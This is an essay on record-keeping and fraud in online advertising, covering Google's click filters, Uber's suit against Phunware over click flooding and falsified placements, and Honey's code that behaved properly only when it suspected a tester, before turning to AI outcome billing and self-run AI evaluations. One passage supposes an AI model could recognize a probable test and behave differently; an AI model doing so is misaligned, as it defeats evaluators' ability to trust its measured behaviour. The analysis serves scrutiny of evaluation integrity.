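The new rule also needs a time limit. If a quarter of a second is too short for a real second look and ten seconds is long enough, the limit has to lie somewhere in between, and Tuzhilin asks whether it should be 0.5 seconds, 1 second or 1.1. Suppose visitors make 15,000 repeat clicks between half a second and one second after the first click, at 50 cents each. Setting the limit at one second instead of half a second takes $7,500 off advertisers' bills. Most filters have a threshold like this, and whoever sets it partly determines the bill, even if they are an engineer who never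 thinks about revenue. By analogy, an AI developer that decides which test runs to discard as technical failures partly determines its own score, though Tuzhilin's report is only about advertising.

Tuzhilin spent a lot of time finding out who set the thresholds. He concluded that engineers did, without input from finance or the business units, except in two cases. One was the double-click policy. In the other, a business unit asked the team to reinvestigate an internet address the team had blocked, because an important customer used it. Tuzhilin thought Google had handled this reasonably.

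### What "reasonable" meant

Tuzhilin was asked whether Google's efforts against invalid clicks were reasonable, and he concluded that they were. He had good grounds for this as a judgment of effort, since Google had a competent team, several layers of filters, human investigators and a process for learning from attacks that got through. He also argued that cheating on invalid clicks would be bad business, because Google stood to lose much more by losing advertisers' trust than it could gain from the extra charges. That is plausible, but the same incentive existed before 2005, when Google was still billing for double-clicks.

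He had only indirect evidence of how well the filters worked. Existing filters had already caught most of what a new filter caught. Only 2% to 3% of the clicks that one recent filter flagged had not been caught by the others. Later, slower checks found few invalid clicks that the filters had missed. Advertisers' complaints had risen sharply since late 2004, but refunds had not, and refunds were tiny compared with the value of the clicks that Google filtered out.

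The figures all depend on Google's own ability to recognize a bad click. A scheme that got past the filters, the later checks and the investigators would not appear in any of these figures. Tuzhilin partly acknowledged this when he noted that the later checks might find little because they are poor. He was surprised by how simple most of the filters were, and hypothesized that they did well because most attacks are simple too.

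Conversion data, which came partly from outside Google, showed that advertisers got nearly as many conversions per dollar from Google's partner websites as from its own search pages, where click fraud was less of a problem. Conversions happen on the advertiser's site, so Google could not produce them by adjusting a filter. But only some advertisers shared this data, and the result could reflect lower prices on the partner sites rather than fewer bad clicks, since Google automatically charged less for some suspicious patterns of clicks.

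Tuzhilin wrote that the evidence was "simply not hard enough for me" as a scientist to conclude definitively that Google removed most invalid clicks. He also warned that good overall statistics could hide serious harm to a particular advertiser. The verdict of "reasonable" thus answered the court's question, but advertisers could not use it to work out what share of their bills was wrong. Schmidt's assurance a few weeks later had the same limit. *Google to Eventually Disclose More Click Fraud Data* (Bryant, 2006) reports that he said Google had the problem under control "to the degree that our systems can detect it".

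### Filtering, credits and disputes in 2025 and 2026

Google's *Invalid clicks* still defines an invalid click by the visitor's intent, as one that does not represent "a genuine interest in your business". Google's detection tools now use large language models to review websites, apps and ad placements. Bjorke (2025), in *How we're using AI in new ways to fight invalid traffic*, credits such tools with a 40% reduction in invalid traffic from deceptive or disruptive advertising practices, based on Google's internal data. Higher estimates often come from companies that sell detection. PPC Land (2026) reported that one of them, Lunio, found 72% more invalid traffic in retail search campaigns that used AI Max, a Google automation feature, than in those that did not.

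Google's *Description of Methodology* says that auditors are the only outsiders who may see details of the filters, whose rules otherwise remain secret. The Media Rating Council, an industry body, accredits Google's click counts after an accounting firm has audited them. The audit does not cover clicks in video and app campaigns. Google requires a minimum time between two counted clicks on the same advertisement, but the public description does not give the number. Google estimates that about 80% of invalid clicks are "general", meaning that routine checks such as lists of known robots can catch them. It does not give advertisers separate totals for general and more sophisticated invalid clicks, because cheats could learn from them.

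If Google identifies an invalid click before the end of the billing period, it leaves the click off the bill. If it identifies the click later, it issues a credit "where appropriate and possible". These credits used to appear in billing reports only as line items. The Invalid Activity Credit Report, which Google first documented publicly in 2026 according to PPC Land, breaks them down by campaign and network but still doesn't show which clicks they cover.

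An advertiser that suspects more invalid clicks can request an investigation of the past 60 days. In *About invalid traffic*, Google asks for server logs, IP addresses and the IDs of the suspicious clicks, and says specialists use this information in their review. Another Google help page says the company "doesn't analyze or validate third-party data" in such investigations, so it is unclear how much weight an advertiser's own records carry. Whatever the outcome, Google will not confirm whether it marked a specific click as valid or invalid, for the reason Tuzhilin gave in 2006.

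The contract gives advertisers little further recourse. Under Google's US advertising terms of November 2021, an advertiser's only remedy for improper clicks was to claim credits within 60 days of the invoice, and Google had reasonable discretion over whether to issue them. For display advertisements sold by the view, the advertiser could also use its own ad server's count. If Google's count exceeded that count by more than 10%, the advertiser could claim credit for the excess beyond that margin. For example, if Google counted 1,000,000 views and the advertiser's server counted 850,000, a successful claim would bring a credit for 50,000 views. The terms had no such formula for clicks.

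They also required individual arbitration and ruled out class actions, the route that Lane's Gifts had taken. Google revised the terms in June 2026 to let arbitrators handle similar claims in batches. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Terms of Service Updated For AI Changes After 8 Years* (2026) includes a comparison of the old and new versions written by Google's Gemini model. According to that comparison, there is a 30-day window for opting out of arbitration, and credits remain at Google's reasonable discretion.

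## Falsified install and placement records in app advertising

Google counts the clicks it sells, but companies that advertise mobile apps usually hire an outside tracking company to keep the log, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. Uber still alleged in a San Francisco court that one advertising company had fraudulently obtained about $17 million from it while an outside company was keeping the log.

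### How an install earns credit

When someone playing a phone game taps an ad for a taxi app, the tracking company receives a report of the tap with the time, the name of the game and, if possible, the phone's advertising identifier. The phone opens the app store. Once the user installs and opens the app, code inside it reports the install, and the tracking company searches for earlier ad taps from the same phone.

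A click counts only if it falls within the lookback window, a fixed period before the install. The default is seven days, according to *Lookback window*, a glossary entry by the tracking company AppsFlyer. The last click in that period gets credit for the install. If there are none, the install is "organic" and the advertiser pays no network for it. If a click arrives without an identifier, the tracking company can make a probable match from details such as the phone's model and internet address, usually within a shorter window.

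Fraud filters may block some sources, but the tracking company assigns credit without checking the reported click. According to MobileAction's *How MMP Attribution Works*, the company "does not evaluate or score claims" and applies a fixed set of rules.

### Click flooding

App advertisers often pay per install, so a fake click alone earns nothing, as with payment per sale. *Detection of Click Spamming in Mobile Advertising* identifies this as the reason some sellers of ad space report clicks for huge numbers of people who never clicked. Some of those people will install the app anyway, and the log will already contain a false click that can be credited with the install. This practice is called click flooding or click spamming. AppsFlyer's *Click flooding* explains that an app running in the background, such as a battery saver, can send the clicks without the phone's owner noticing. An app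 can also report every advertisement it displays as a click.

Suppose 10,000 people install an app each week unprompted by any advertisement. If a network reports false clicks covering 20% of their phones, it can claim 2,000 of the installs. At $3 each, the advertiser pays $6,000 a week for installs it would have had anyway. As with cookie stuffing, the network only needs to reach enough people, and a famous app is the best target.

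Timing reveals click flooding, as it does cookie stuffing. By AppsFlyer's benchmark, about 75% of installs normally come within an hour of the click and 94% within a day. On flooded phones, the time between click and install varies much more. Branch's *Click flooding* treats a fairly even spread of these times as a warning sign. In a separate guide to its fraud rules, Branch notes that most installs from click spamming come more than three hours after the click.

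To put numbers on this, suppose the country has 10 million phones and the network floods 2 million of them at regular intervals.

| Source of 2,000 credited installs | Within an hour of the click | Within a day of the click | False clicks per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real clicks, at AppsFlyer's benchmark | 1,500 | 1,880 | None |
| One false click per phone per week | About 12 | About 286 | 2 million |
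| One false click per phone per day | About 83 | 2,000 | 14 million |

A network can shorten the gaps by sending false clicks more often, as in the last row. But then only one click in 7,000 leads to an install, and AppsFlyer lists a low rate of installs per click as another sign of flooding. Like eBay's timing comparison, these patterns can reveal a suspicious source but not which of its installs were unearned.

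The same arithmetic explains why flooding mostly takes credit for organic installs and not for those of rival networks. Under the last-click rule, a false click takes credit for a rival's install only if it lands between the real click and the install. If that gap is an hour and the flooder sends one false click a week to each phone, it will succeed on fewer than 1% of the phones it covers.

### Uber, its agency and Phunware

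Uber hired Fetch, a London advertising agency, to run its mobile campaign from 2014 to early 2017. Fetch placed the ads through ad networks, including Phunware, of Austin, Texas. These networks bought space from apps and websites. TUNE was the tracking company.

YouAppi (2020), another of the networks, described each company's role in a court brief that cited Uber's own complaint. TUNE tracked the clicks and decided who got credit for each install. Fetch compiled what the networks reported into "transparency reports", which Uber used to judge the networks' quality. Uber cared about placement because it had barred its advertisements from certain sites.

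In early 2017 consumers complained about seeing Uber's advertisements on Breitbart, one of the barred sites. According to MediaPost's *Uber Files Lawsuit Against Fetch Media for Ad Fraud*, Uber alleged that its records had listed clicks from Breitbart under names such as "Magic_Puzzles" and "Snooker Champion". Uber then suspended the campaign and saw no substantial fall in total installs.

Several lawsuits followed, partly about fraud and partly about unpaid bills:

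- **Uber against Fetch.** Uber sued in federal court in September 2017 and dropped the case on December 22, saying it would pursue related claims in state court, as The Independent reported. It had already named Fetch in a state-court claim that November. Accounts that describe Uber as simply giving up are therefore misleading. The two later reached a court-approved settlement, according to YouAppi's brief.
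- **Fetch against Uber.** Fetch denied the fraud and sued for more than $19 million in unpaid invoices, according to Chapman, in *Fetch countersues Uber after being accused of click fraud in mobile ads*. It said Uber had raised the issue only after months of not paying, and that Fetch had helped it gain more than 37 million users. If that number came from credited installs, it rested on the records in dispute.
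- **Phunware against Uber.** Phunware sued on September 26, 2017 for about $3 million in unpaid invoices. Uber responded in November with the claims that turned the case into one about fraud.

Uber expanded those claims in July 2019, adding Phunware's chief executive and three former employees as defendants and accusing them of racketeering. According to AdExchanger's *Inside Uber’s Fraud Suit Against Phunware*, Uber alleged that flooding had generated most of the installs credited to Phunware. Uber also alleged that most of the traffic Phunware bought for Uber came from automatic redirects, in which a web page sends the phone to the app store without the user tapping an ad.

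Uber also accused Phunware of falsifying where advertisements ran. It said Phunware wrote scripts that picked an app's name at random from a prepared list and entered it as the placement. It also said Phunware wrote the names of dozens of apps directly into the data going to TUNE, so that clicks from banned sites appeared to come from acceptable ones. In one alleged example, Phunware reported clicks from the game "Temple Run 2" when the real source was a pornography search engine that redirected visitors to the app store. Uber also alleged that staff used disappearing messages to avoid leaving evidence, and that Phunware paid banned publishers to keep quiet.

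### What discovery produced and what the settlement left open

Reed Smith, the law firm that represented Uber, makes the fullest claims about the evidence. It says that discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, confirmed the flooding and the redirects. Two former Phunware employees had investigated internally and found that the company was billing Uber for clicks it had not delivered. On October 31, 2016, a Phunware employee emailed colleagues that it was time to "spin some more BS to Uber to keep the lights on". The email is damaging, but it does not show how many installs were false.

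CHEQ's *10 Crucial Lessons from the $6m Uber Ad fraud settlement* quotes more of the court material. CHEQ sells protection against click fraud, so its choice of quotations may not be neutral. One defendant wrote in 2019 that they had not been buying "fake users" but poor traffic, and "falsifying the placement". That would be an admission about the placement records but not about the installs, since a real person can install an app after visiting a banned site.

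CHEQ also reports that Uber concluded about 90% of the installs it paid Phunware for were organic, though this is a party's estimate. Kevin Frisch, who had run this kind of marketing at Uber, gave an example of how such traffic could look like a bargain. A manager who normally pays $40 for a true install finds a source charging $5. If 90% of the cheap installs are organic, each additional user from that source costs $50. Frisch said that such a manager is more likely to celebrate than to investigate.

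Nobody can now check Uber's estimate against Phunware's full records. Reed Smith says that Phunware destroyed the logs showing exactly where it had placed the advertisements, along with the files of an employee who had investigated the fraud. In July 2020 Uber asked the judge for $17 million and for terminating sanctions, which end a party's case without a trial. Albarazi (2020), in *Uber Says Co. Destroyed Proof It Posted Ads On Porn Sites*, reported that Uber called the destruction intentional.

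The court granted the sanctions on August 12. It struck out Phunware's claim for the invoices and its answer to Uber's accusations, as Phunware's *Settlement Agreement and Mutual General Release* (2020) records. The ruling supports Uber's complaint about the missing evidence. But because it cut the case short, no trial tested the flooding allegations.

The parties settled for $6 million on October 9, 2020. Phunware owed $4.5 million in three installments, and insurers paid $1.5 million on behalf of the four individuals. Every party denied wrongdoing, and none admitted liability in the agreement. Phunware also gave up its claims against Uber. It paid the last installment in September 2021, and the court case formally ended on October 13, according to Phunware (2021).

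Uber may have accepted $6 million, about a third of what it had asked for, because Phunware could not have paid much more. Phunware's *Form 10-Q* (2020), a quarterly report to investors, lists $1.1 million in unrestricted cash at the end of September 2020 and quarterly revenue of $3.1 million. The $6 million is therefore not a reliable estimate of the fraud.

### An independent log of false reports

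If Uber's account is right, TUNE could have done its job perfectly and still credited the wrong party. Its log would correctly show when a click was reported under the name "Temple Run 2", and TUNE could also have matched that click to an install and applied the last-click rule correctly. The error was in treating the report as proof that somebody had clicked in the game. A tamper-evident log, which reveals later changes to its entries, would have preserved the false name.

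The independent log also could not replace the missing evidence, because TUNE's entries held only the names it had received. The logs that Reed Smith describes as showing the real placements belonged to Phunware, which had the strongest reason to lose them.

By inference from the advertising case, an outside company that stores an AI developer's test transcripts could end up in TUNE's position. If the developer runs the tests and sends the transcripts, the company can prove what it received and when, but it cannot tell from the transcripts alone whether the developer sent every run or whether they came from the model the developer named.

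In June 2019 Uber sued five other networks that Fetch had used, including YouAppi. Uber found some of its best evidence by comparing the networks' reports with figures from elsewhere. AdExchanger's *Is Uber’s New Ad Fraud Lawsuit Futile Or Game Changing?* gives the example of a flashlight app with 54,735 daily users, from which YouAppi's reporting implied 55,430 clicks a day on Uber's advertisements, or about one per user. Two related networks, BidMotion and Hydrane, said they had bought most of their ad space through exchanges such as MoPub. When Uber asked MoPub, it said it was unaware of any such purchases.

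These comparisons did not decide the cases. The owner of Taptica, another of the five, paid Uber $1.7 million to settle in December 2020, without any court finding of wrongdoing (Alliance News, *Tremor To Pay USD1.7 Million To Settle Uber Lawsuit*, 2020). YouAppi argued that it could not have falsified the records because TUNE had tracked the clicks and Fetch had written the transparency reports. According to YouAppi's brief, the judge had already found an earlier version of Uber's complaint inadequate on this point because Uber had not explained how YouAppi would know that the click counts were false. Dividing the record among several companies had made it harder for any one of them to control, but it had also made it harder to determine who was responsible for its contents.

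The judge also questioned whether the excess clicks had harmed Uber, because nobody got paid for a click that did not lead to an install. Almost every click in a flood goes unpaid, but a few precede an organic install, and Uber is harmed when it pays for those. To find them, Uber needed to know which users would have installed the app anyway.

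## Honey: software that kept the rules when it suspected a tester

An advertiser that distrusts the records can run its own test by clicking an affiliate's link, buying something and checking who gets the credit. Hogan and Dunning, once eBay's two largest affiliates, defeated such tests by not stuffing cookies on computers near the offices of eBay and Commission Junction. Honey, a shopping extension that PayPal owns, used a more precise method. Its code checked for signs that a particular user might be a tester and followed the affiliate networks' rules if it found any.

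Honey is a free browser extension that offers to search for coupon codes at checkout and earns commissions through affiliate networks. PayPal bought it in 2020 for $4 billion. In December 2024, the YouTuber MegaLag accused it of taking commissions that belonged to other affiliates, in a video that reached 18 million viewers.

### Why checkout software can always be last

A blog loses contact with its readers once they follow a link to an advertiser, but a browser extension is still running when they pay. Suppose a shopper clicks a reviewer's affiliate link and puts a laptop in the cart. At the checkout, the extension offers to look for coupons. When the shopper clicks the offer, the extension opens its own affiliate link, and a new cookie replaces the reviewer's. Under the last-click rule, the extension's owner gets the whole commission.

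A group of online creators is suing PayPal over this. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss Second Amended Complaint* (2026), they allege that Honey opened its affiliate link in a hidden tab for a couple of seconds and that, at least until December 2024, it did so even if it had found no coupon or the shopper had merely closed the box. Their expert made two identical purchases from Dell through the affiliate link of one plaintiff, a YouTube channel about technology, using Honey only during the second. The channel received a commission only for the first.

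Networks have long had rules against this. In *Honey's Dieselgate*, Edelman dates the first rules to 2002 and describes two requirements. The shopper must actually click the software's link, and the software must "stand down", meaning it may not even show its offer, if another affiliate has already referred the shopper. Without the stand-down rule, reviewers and bloggers would lose commissions to software and might promote other advertisers instead. Advertisers want to keep these reviewers and bloggers because they tend to bring in people who would not otherwise have bought, whereas an extension is often credited with a purchase the shopper had already decided to make.

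The wording varies by network. Rakuten Advertising's policy, which the creators quote in their *Second Amended Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2026), forbids software from activating its link "for the duration of the browser session". The creators also cite a December 2024 survey of nine large networks, in which seven said they required browser extensions to stand down. They argue the other two have equivalent rules. One has merged into Awin, which pays only for links that visitors follow intentionally, and a contract from the other bans forced and simulated clicks.

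### The four signs

Edelman published his analysis of Honey in December 2025. MegaLag had worked out most of the findings and asked him to check them from scratch. The title refers to Volkswagen, which programmed some diesel engines to turn on their emission controls only during laboratory tests. Honey's equivalent was a feature called selective stand-down, which looked for four signs of a tester:

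- The account was less than 30 days old.
- The account had earned few reward points. Honey gives shoppers points for purchases, and 1,000 points buy a $10 gift card.
- Honey's server had put the user on a blacklist.
- The browser held cookies from tools that people in the affiliate industry log in to, including the dashboards of Commission Junction, Rakuten and Awin.

Any one of these signs made Honey stand down. When it found none, it showed its offer even if another affiliate had referred the shopper. Edelman stresses that the same user in the same situation always got the same result. The code also treated an account as blacklisted if its email address contained the word "test".

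Honey's staff could change the thresholds on the server without updating the software. Edelman compares two versions of the settings file:

| Sign | June 2022 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New account | Under 30 days, at Rakuten's merchants only | No longer in the file |
| Few points, Rakuten's merchants | Under 501 (about $5) | Under 5,001 (about $50) |
| Few points, most other merchants | No minimum | Under 65,000 ($650) |
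| Blacklist | Checked | Checked |
| Industry cookies | Checked | Checked |

In 2022, Honey ignored the stand-down rule for nearly all ordinary shoppers at most merchants. A copy of the file from April 2023 has the same settings. By October 2025, Honey ignored the rule only for shoppers with a large points balance, or a moderate one at Rakuten's merchants. Edelman infers that PayPal raised the general threshold after MegaLag's first video and forgot the separate, lower one for Rakuten. The copies are too far apart in time to confirm when the change was made.

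Honey had special settings for a few merchants. Edelman writes that shoppers at Booking.com needed 120,000 points before Honey would ignore the rule, and the creators' complaint repeats this. But the file he prints sets that threshold at 1,001 and has 120,000 in a field about ad blockers.

eBay got the best treatment. Whatever the settings file contained, a line in the code made Honey stand down on ebay.com, and for some eBay links it did so for 24 hours instead of the usual one. Edelman attributes this to eBay's reputation for being tough on affiliates after the Hogan and Dunning prosecutions. (He writes that he was the one who caught them, and that an FBI agent's declaration credits him.) No public document gives Honey's reason, but his guess is plausible. If he is right, the threat of prosecution protected eBay in a way that contract terms alone did not protect other advertisers.

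According to the complaint, even a full stand-down by Honey lasted only six minutes until at least April 2023, and later an hour, although the networks' rules set no such limit. Under the six-minute limit, a shopper who spent ten minutes comparing two laptops could still have seen Honey's offer.

### How Edelman checked

Edelman first tested the extension by hand. With an account that had few points, Honey stood down. He then raised the number of points and changed nothing else, and Honey showed its offer. Next he kept the high balance but began by logging in to a Commission Junction page, and Honey stood down again. He repeated the comparison between low and high balances over several days and at several merchants, with the same result each time. To avoid spending thousands of dollars to earn the points, he used a network tool to falsify the balance that the server sent to the extension.

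The behavior alone might have had an innocent explanation, so Edelman also examined how the software made its decisions. The settings file listed the thresholds and the dashboards whose cookies the extension should look for. The more than 1.5 million lines of code showed how Honey used them. For each setting, the software compared the user's value *v* with a threshold *t*, and if *v* was less than *t* for even one setting, Honey stood down. For example, an industry cookie set *v* to 0 against a threshold of 1. Edelman could also recover the programmers' original names for functions and variables from an iPhone version that Honey had released.

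The last source was telemetry, the reports the extension sends to Honey's server about its own operation. In the first test, the extension sent "uP:5001", meaning the user had fewer than 5,001 points. In the second, it sent "ssd", the programmers' abbreviation for selective stand-down, meaning the user had passed every check. In the third, it sent "gca", the code for an industry cookie.

This is strong evidence because the settings, the code and the telemetry all predict the behavior in the tests. It is weakest on the blacklist, because the code shows that the extension asked the server whether to stand down, but not whom the server listed. Edelman explains that the server could single out people who had complained, or internet addresses in certain places, but does not show that it did. The complaint instead describes the blacklist as a small set of merchant sites with special rules.

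Edelman has a commercial reason to argue that ordinary testing is inadequate. He is chief scientist of VPT Digital, which monitors shopping extensions for clients, and he published the analysis on its site as well as his own, in a post that also promotes VPT's monitoring. But he included excerpts of the code, recordings of the tests and the script he used to change the points balance, so others could repeat his work. PayPal has not denied that the code existed.

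### Tests that would have passed

Edelman writes that testers routinely install an extension on a fresh computer, create an account and look for violations straight away. In October 2025 such a test would have found nothing, because a new account has no points. It would also have found nothing at Rakuten's merchants in 2022, where Honey stood down for any account less than 30 days old, so a tester on a short contract would have finished before the violations began.

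At other networks' merchants in 2022, a new account was not enough to make Honey stand down, so Edelman's claim that it always did so on new accounts is too broad for that period. A tester who had logged in to a network's dashboard beforehand, as testers often do, would have seen no violation there, but one with a clean browser could have. This may explain how VPT recorded violations on accounts with few points. By January 2026, VPT had 401 videos of Honey breaking stand-down rules at 119 merchants.

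Earning the points honestly would have been expensive. If a merchant gives back 1% of each purchase, a tester has to spend $65,000 to collect $650 worth of points. Most of Edelman's clients gave him no budget for test purchases. And if Honey blacklisted a tester who reported a violation, the extension would obey the rules the next time that person tested it. To get around the blacklisting, the tester would have to suspect it, open a new account and build up its history from nothing.

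Repeating the test does not help either. Suppose an extension breaks the rule on half of all shopping trips, and a tester samples ten trips at random. The chance of missing every violation is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. But if every trip uses an account with one of the four signs, the tester will miss every violation, however many trips they sample. An AI model that can recognize a probable test could presumably defeat repeated testing in the same way, even if nobody designed it to.

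### PayPal's reply

PayPal responded on January 15, 2026 in a statement to a trade publication, Hello Partner (2026). A spokesperson said the company had identified the code and that it "no longer has an impact". The code dated from before PayPal's acquisition of Honey and appeared to affect less than 0.1% of its traffic. PayPal added that Honey supports "billions" of shopping trips. Even 0.1% of two billion trips would be two million.

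Edelman's *In Reply to Honey’s Response* accepts that the code is old but points out that its settings are more recent. PayPal completed its acquisition of Honey in January 2020, and the points threshold for most merchants rose from zero to 65,000 at some point after April 2023. Someone working on Honey under PayPal's ownership must therefore have known about the feature, and Edelman concludes that PayPal's staff knew what Honey was doing. The files don't show who these people were or how senior.

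He dismisses the 0.1% as beside the point. Few users work in affiliate marketing, he writes, but they are the people whose tests would have exposed the violations. He seems to assume that PayPal was counting users from whom Honey hid. PayPal may instead have been counting shopping trips on which Honey ignored the stand-down rule. If so, MegaLag's objection is more useful. PPC Land reports his argument that the percentage means little without a date, because the settings changed so much. A figure from late 2025, when shoppers at most merchants needed 65,000 points, would be no guide to 2022.

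PayPal also said that it had only recently discovered the code and had then deactivated it. MegaLag says he described the mechanism in a request for comment on December 18, 2025, and that PayPal's lawyers replied with a letter calling his reporting defamatory and Honey's practices legal. PayPal switched the code off on January 13, the day after Rakuten expelled Honey.

### Sanctions and a return

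Three networks acted against Honey within ten days in January 2026. Rakuten Advertising terminated Honey on January 12, which cut it off from about 2,000 merchants. On January 16, Impact.com found that Honey had broken its policies, suspended its account and removed it from the marketplace where affiliates find new advertisers. Impact.com also planned a software update to block this kind of manipulation automatically, according to Affiverse. Awin's chief executive, Ross, wrote in *Awin Group Statement on Honey Investigation and Remediation Path* on January 21 that an internal investigation had confirmed breaches of Awin's policies. Awin suspended Honey's payments and its access to new advertisers.

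SBC News (2026) reported that Honey offered to pay for an inspection of its source code by the networks, or by a third party they agreed on, and to give notice of important changes to its stand-down logic. The second promise matters because an inspector who read only the code would have seen that it compared a user's points with a threshold, but not the threshold's value, which was in a file on Honey's server. The inspector would also need the settings and their history.

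In *Honey Hiding from Testers*, Edelman predicted that Rakuten would take Honey back, because expulsion reduced the network's revenue. In May, PPC Land reported that Honey had returned to Rakuten Advertising after adopting free software that signals when an extension should stand down. The software came from Rakuten Rewards, Rakuten's cashback business. Some critics had called the expulsion hypocritical, since Rakuten runs a shopping extension that competes with Honey, but Edelman believed Rakuten's stated reason.

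Edelman also argues that Honey's concealment best explains why networks had not banned it sooner, but for Rakuten, at least, this can't be the whole explanation. The complaint cites internal emails between Rakuten and PayPal as showing that Honey repeatedly broke the network's stand-down policies. According to MegaLag, these violations run from July 2020 to at least May 2025. The public version of the complaint blacks out the details, but Rakuten evidently knew of some violations for years while it kept earning fees from Honey's sales.

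Honey has still lost merchant partners. It had about 35,000 in December 2024 and just over 28,000 in August 2026, according to a researcher whose figures MegaLag presented. Apple was among those that left.

Other extensions now face similar accusations. In July 2026 Bloomberg reported that Phia, a shopping extension that Phoebe Gates co-founded, had taken credit for sales it did not drive. The allegations include cookie stuffing and breaking stand-down rules. Edelman (2026) made further allegations in August in *More Phia Affiliate Misconduct*.

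### The creators' lawsuit

Creators first sued PayPal on December 29, 2024, a week after MegaLag's first video. PayPal argued that they had lost commissions because of the last-click rule, which it did not control. Judge Beth Labson Freeman dismissed the case on November 21, 2025. Her main reason, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *PayPal’s Honey Sheds Influencers’ Affiliate Link Hijacking Suit* (2025), was that the creators had not shown that their contracts entitled them to the commissions. She allowed them to try again.

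In their new complaint, filed in January 2026, the creators quoted the contracts and added the two Dell purchases and Edelman's findings about testers. They also had to show that each of the eleven plaintiffs had lost at least one commission, but the Dell purchases involved only one of them. So they ran a simulation based on figures such as the number of people who use Honey. An affiliate with 100 eligible sales lost at least one commission in all 1,000 runs.

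Even if Honey took the commission on only one sale in ten, independently each time, the chance that it took none of the commissions on the 100 sales would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 100,000. But the simulation depends on assumptions about how often Honey took a commission, and it cannot identify which sales were affected. PayPal objected that a statistical probability of injury was not enough. Freeman answered that the precedents PayPal cited concerned the likelihood of future harm, whereas the creators alleged past losses on specific transactions. PayPal also argued that the Dell purchases could support only the one plaintiff involved. Freeman disagreed because the creators alleged that the same software had harmed all of them in the same way.

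On June 22, 2026, Freeman let all seven of their claims proceed, including claims under federal and California computer-fraud laws. PayPal had argued that affiliate identification codes had no inherent value because they were only short strings of characters. She answered that the same could be said of paper money. PayPal also argued that many purchases would not have happened without Honey's coupons and rewards. Freeman accepted that this might be true but said it would affect the damages, not whether the case could continue. A coupon can persuade a hesitant shopper, so an extension may have caused a sale even though the rules required it to stand down.

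At this stage a judge takes the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true and asks whether they would amount to a valid claim, so the ruling is not a finding that PayPal did anything wrong. PayPal disputes liability. *PayPal Honey Affiliate Lawsuit* (Levine, 2025) reports that the case was still pending at the end of July, with no settlement and no certified class. The June order is the latest ruling that the creators' lawyers list in Cohen Milstein's *In Re PayPal Honey Browser Extension Litigation*. A separate suit by British users of Honey failed that June, but it concerned discounts and privacy, not affiliates' commissions.

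### What Honey's own log may prove

The next stage, discovery, could replace the simulation with records of individual sales. MegaLag says Honey logged every stand-down decision from the start, along with the rule that produced it and the affiliate link the shopper originally clicked. Edelman's recordings support part of this, since they show the extension sending each decision and the reason for it to Honey's server.

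If PayPal kept these reports, every "ssd" entry marks a visit on which Honey knowingly ignored the stand-down rule. To prove a lost commission, the creators would have to match the entries with the networks' sales records, because the shopper may have ignored Honey's offer or bought nothing. The matched records would be far better evidence than eBay had against Dunning, when it could only estimate the unearned share from the timing of purchases.

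Honey presumably kept such a damaging record because its engineers needed accurate reports to check that the feature worked, and they were not writing those reports for advertisers. A log can therefore be reliable evidence against the party that keeps it, unless that party destroys it, as Phunware did with its placement logs.

The same may be true of an AI developer's internal logs, though this is an inference. Engineers who need to know why a model passed or failed a test have a reason to keep accurate records, whatever the company later publishes. Outsiders would find those records harder to get than Honey's. Edelman could read Honey's telemetry without PayPal's permission because the extension sent it from his own computer, but a developer that runs its own tests can keep all the records on its own servers.

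## Who keeps the records in an AI evaluation, and what has gone wrong

Some AI companies already get paid much as affiliates do. They sell software that answers a business's customers and charge a fee for each conversation the software resolves, based on their own count.

### Paying for each resolved conversation

Intercom charges $0.99 per "outcome" for its customer-service agent, Fin, according to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*. The basic outcome is a resolution, which is "confirmed" if the customer replies with something like "That helped" and "assumed" if the customer leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help. Intercom charges the same for both. If a customer gives up in frustration, the conversation therefore counts as a success unless Fin detects the frustration and hands the conversation to a person.

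Fin also works with other companies' help-desk software. There it costs $49 a month for the first 50 outcomes and $0.99 for each one after that, and 24 hours of silence counts as an assumed resolution. The pricing page gives an example in which 100 outcomes cost $99.50, but the listed prices add up to $98.50.

Some of the rules protect the buyer. Intercom doesn't charge if Fin's last message was a question, and it removes the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period. The charge would presumably stand if the customer telephoned instead. The rules are not quite consistent. Intercom promises never to charge once a customer asks for a person, but elsewhere on the same page it says it does charge if Fin has been set to collect details first and the customer then stops replying.

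A user's silence doesn't always mean their problem was solved. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* (2025), a post on Intercom's forum, a customer called bosbeest reported that Fin took part in 40 tickets over four weeks and that Intercom's software marked 16 of them as resolved. After reading those 16, bosbeest judged that Fin had solved only 7, which is 17.5% of the 40 tickets instead of the reported 40%. (The post says 12.5%, apparently by mistake.) If Intercom charged for all 16, each problem Fin solved cost $2.26. Sixteen tickets from one customer can't give a general error rate, but they show how much the billed event can differ from what the buyer wants.

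At an event that month, Intercom had said it would not charge for a conversation if a human colleague replied after Fin. Its staff told bosbeest on the forum that this statement was mistaken. The charge stands unless the customer asks for further help.

Zendesk, a competitor, has used a stricter rule since May 2026. After 72 hours of silence, a large language model reads the conversation and judges whether the AI agent satisfied the request. If not, the conversation does not count against the buyer's allowance. This must catch some of the frustrated customers. But the text of a conversation can't show whether the advice worked when the customer tried it, and the check that decides Zendesk's fee is part of its own product.

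Buyers can look up the individual conversations behind an Intercom bill, and Zendesk (2026) added a similar table in May. Google still doesn't offer this for clicks. Contesting a charge is harder. Under Intercom's *Terms of Service* (2025), fees are non-refundable with few exceptions, extra charges depend on the "actual amount of usage", and disputes go to arbitration instead of a jury. The payment clauses give no procedure for challenging a particular outcome. Customers also may not publish information about how well the service performs, so a buyer who finds 9 wrong out of 16 will have trouble comparing that with other buyers' results.

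### From test question to published score

Most AI evaluations lead to an announced score rather than an invoice, and buyers, investors and governments then rely on that score. The company that develops an AI system usually runs many of the tests and reports the results itself.

Suppose a developer tests a new model on a benchmark (a set of tasks with a method of scoring the answers) of 500 programming problems. The developer first picks one of the several versions of the model that usually exist near the end of training. It then needs a harness, which is the prompts, tools, time limits and scoring code around the model. The harness gives the model each problem and saves a transcript, the full record of the questions, the model's actions and its answers. A scoring program marks each attempt as a success or a failure, but a person or another AI model marks open-ended answers. The developer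 sets aside any runs that it considers invalid, for example because a server crashed, and publishes the percentage solved.

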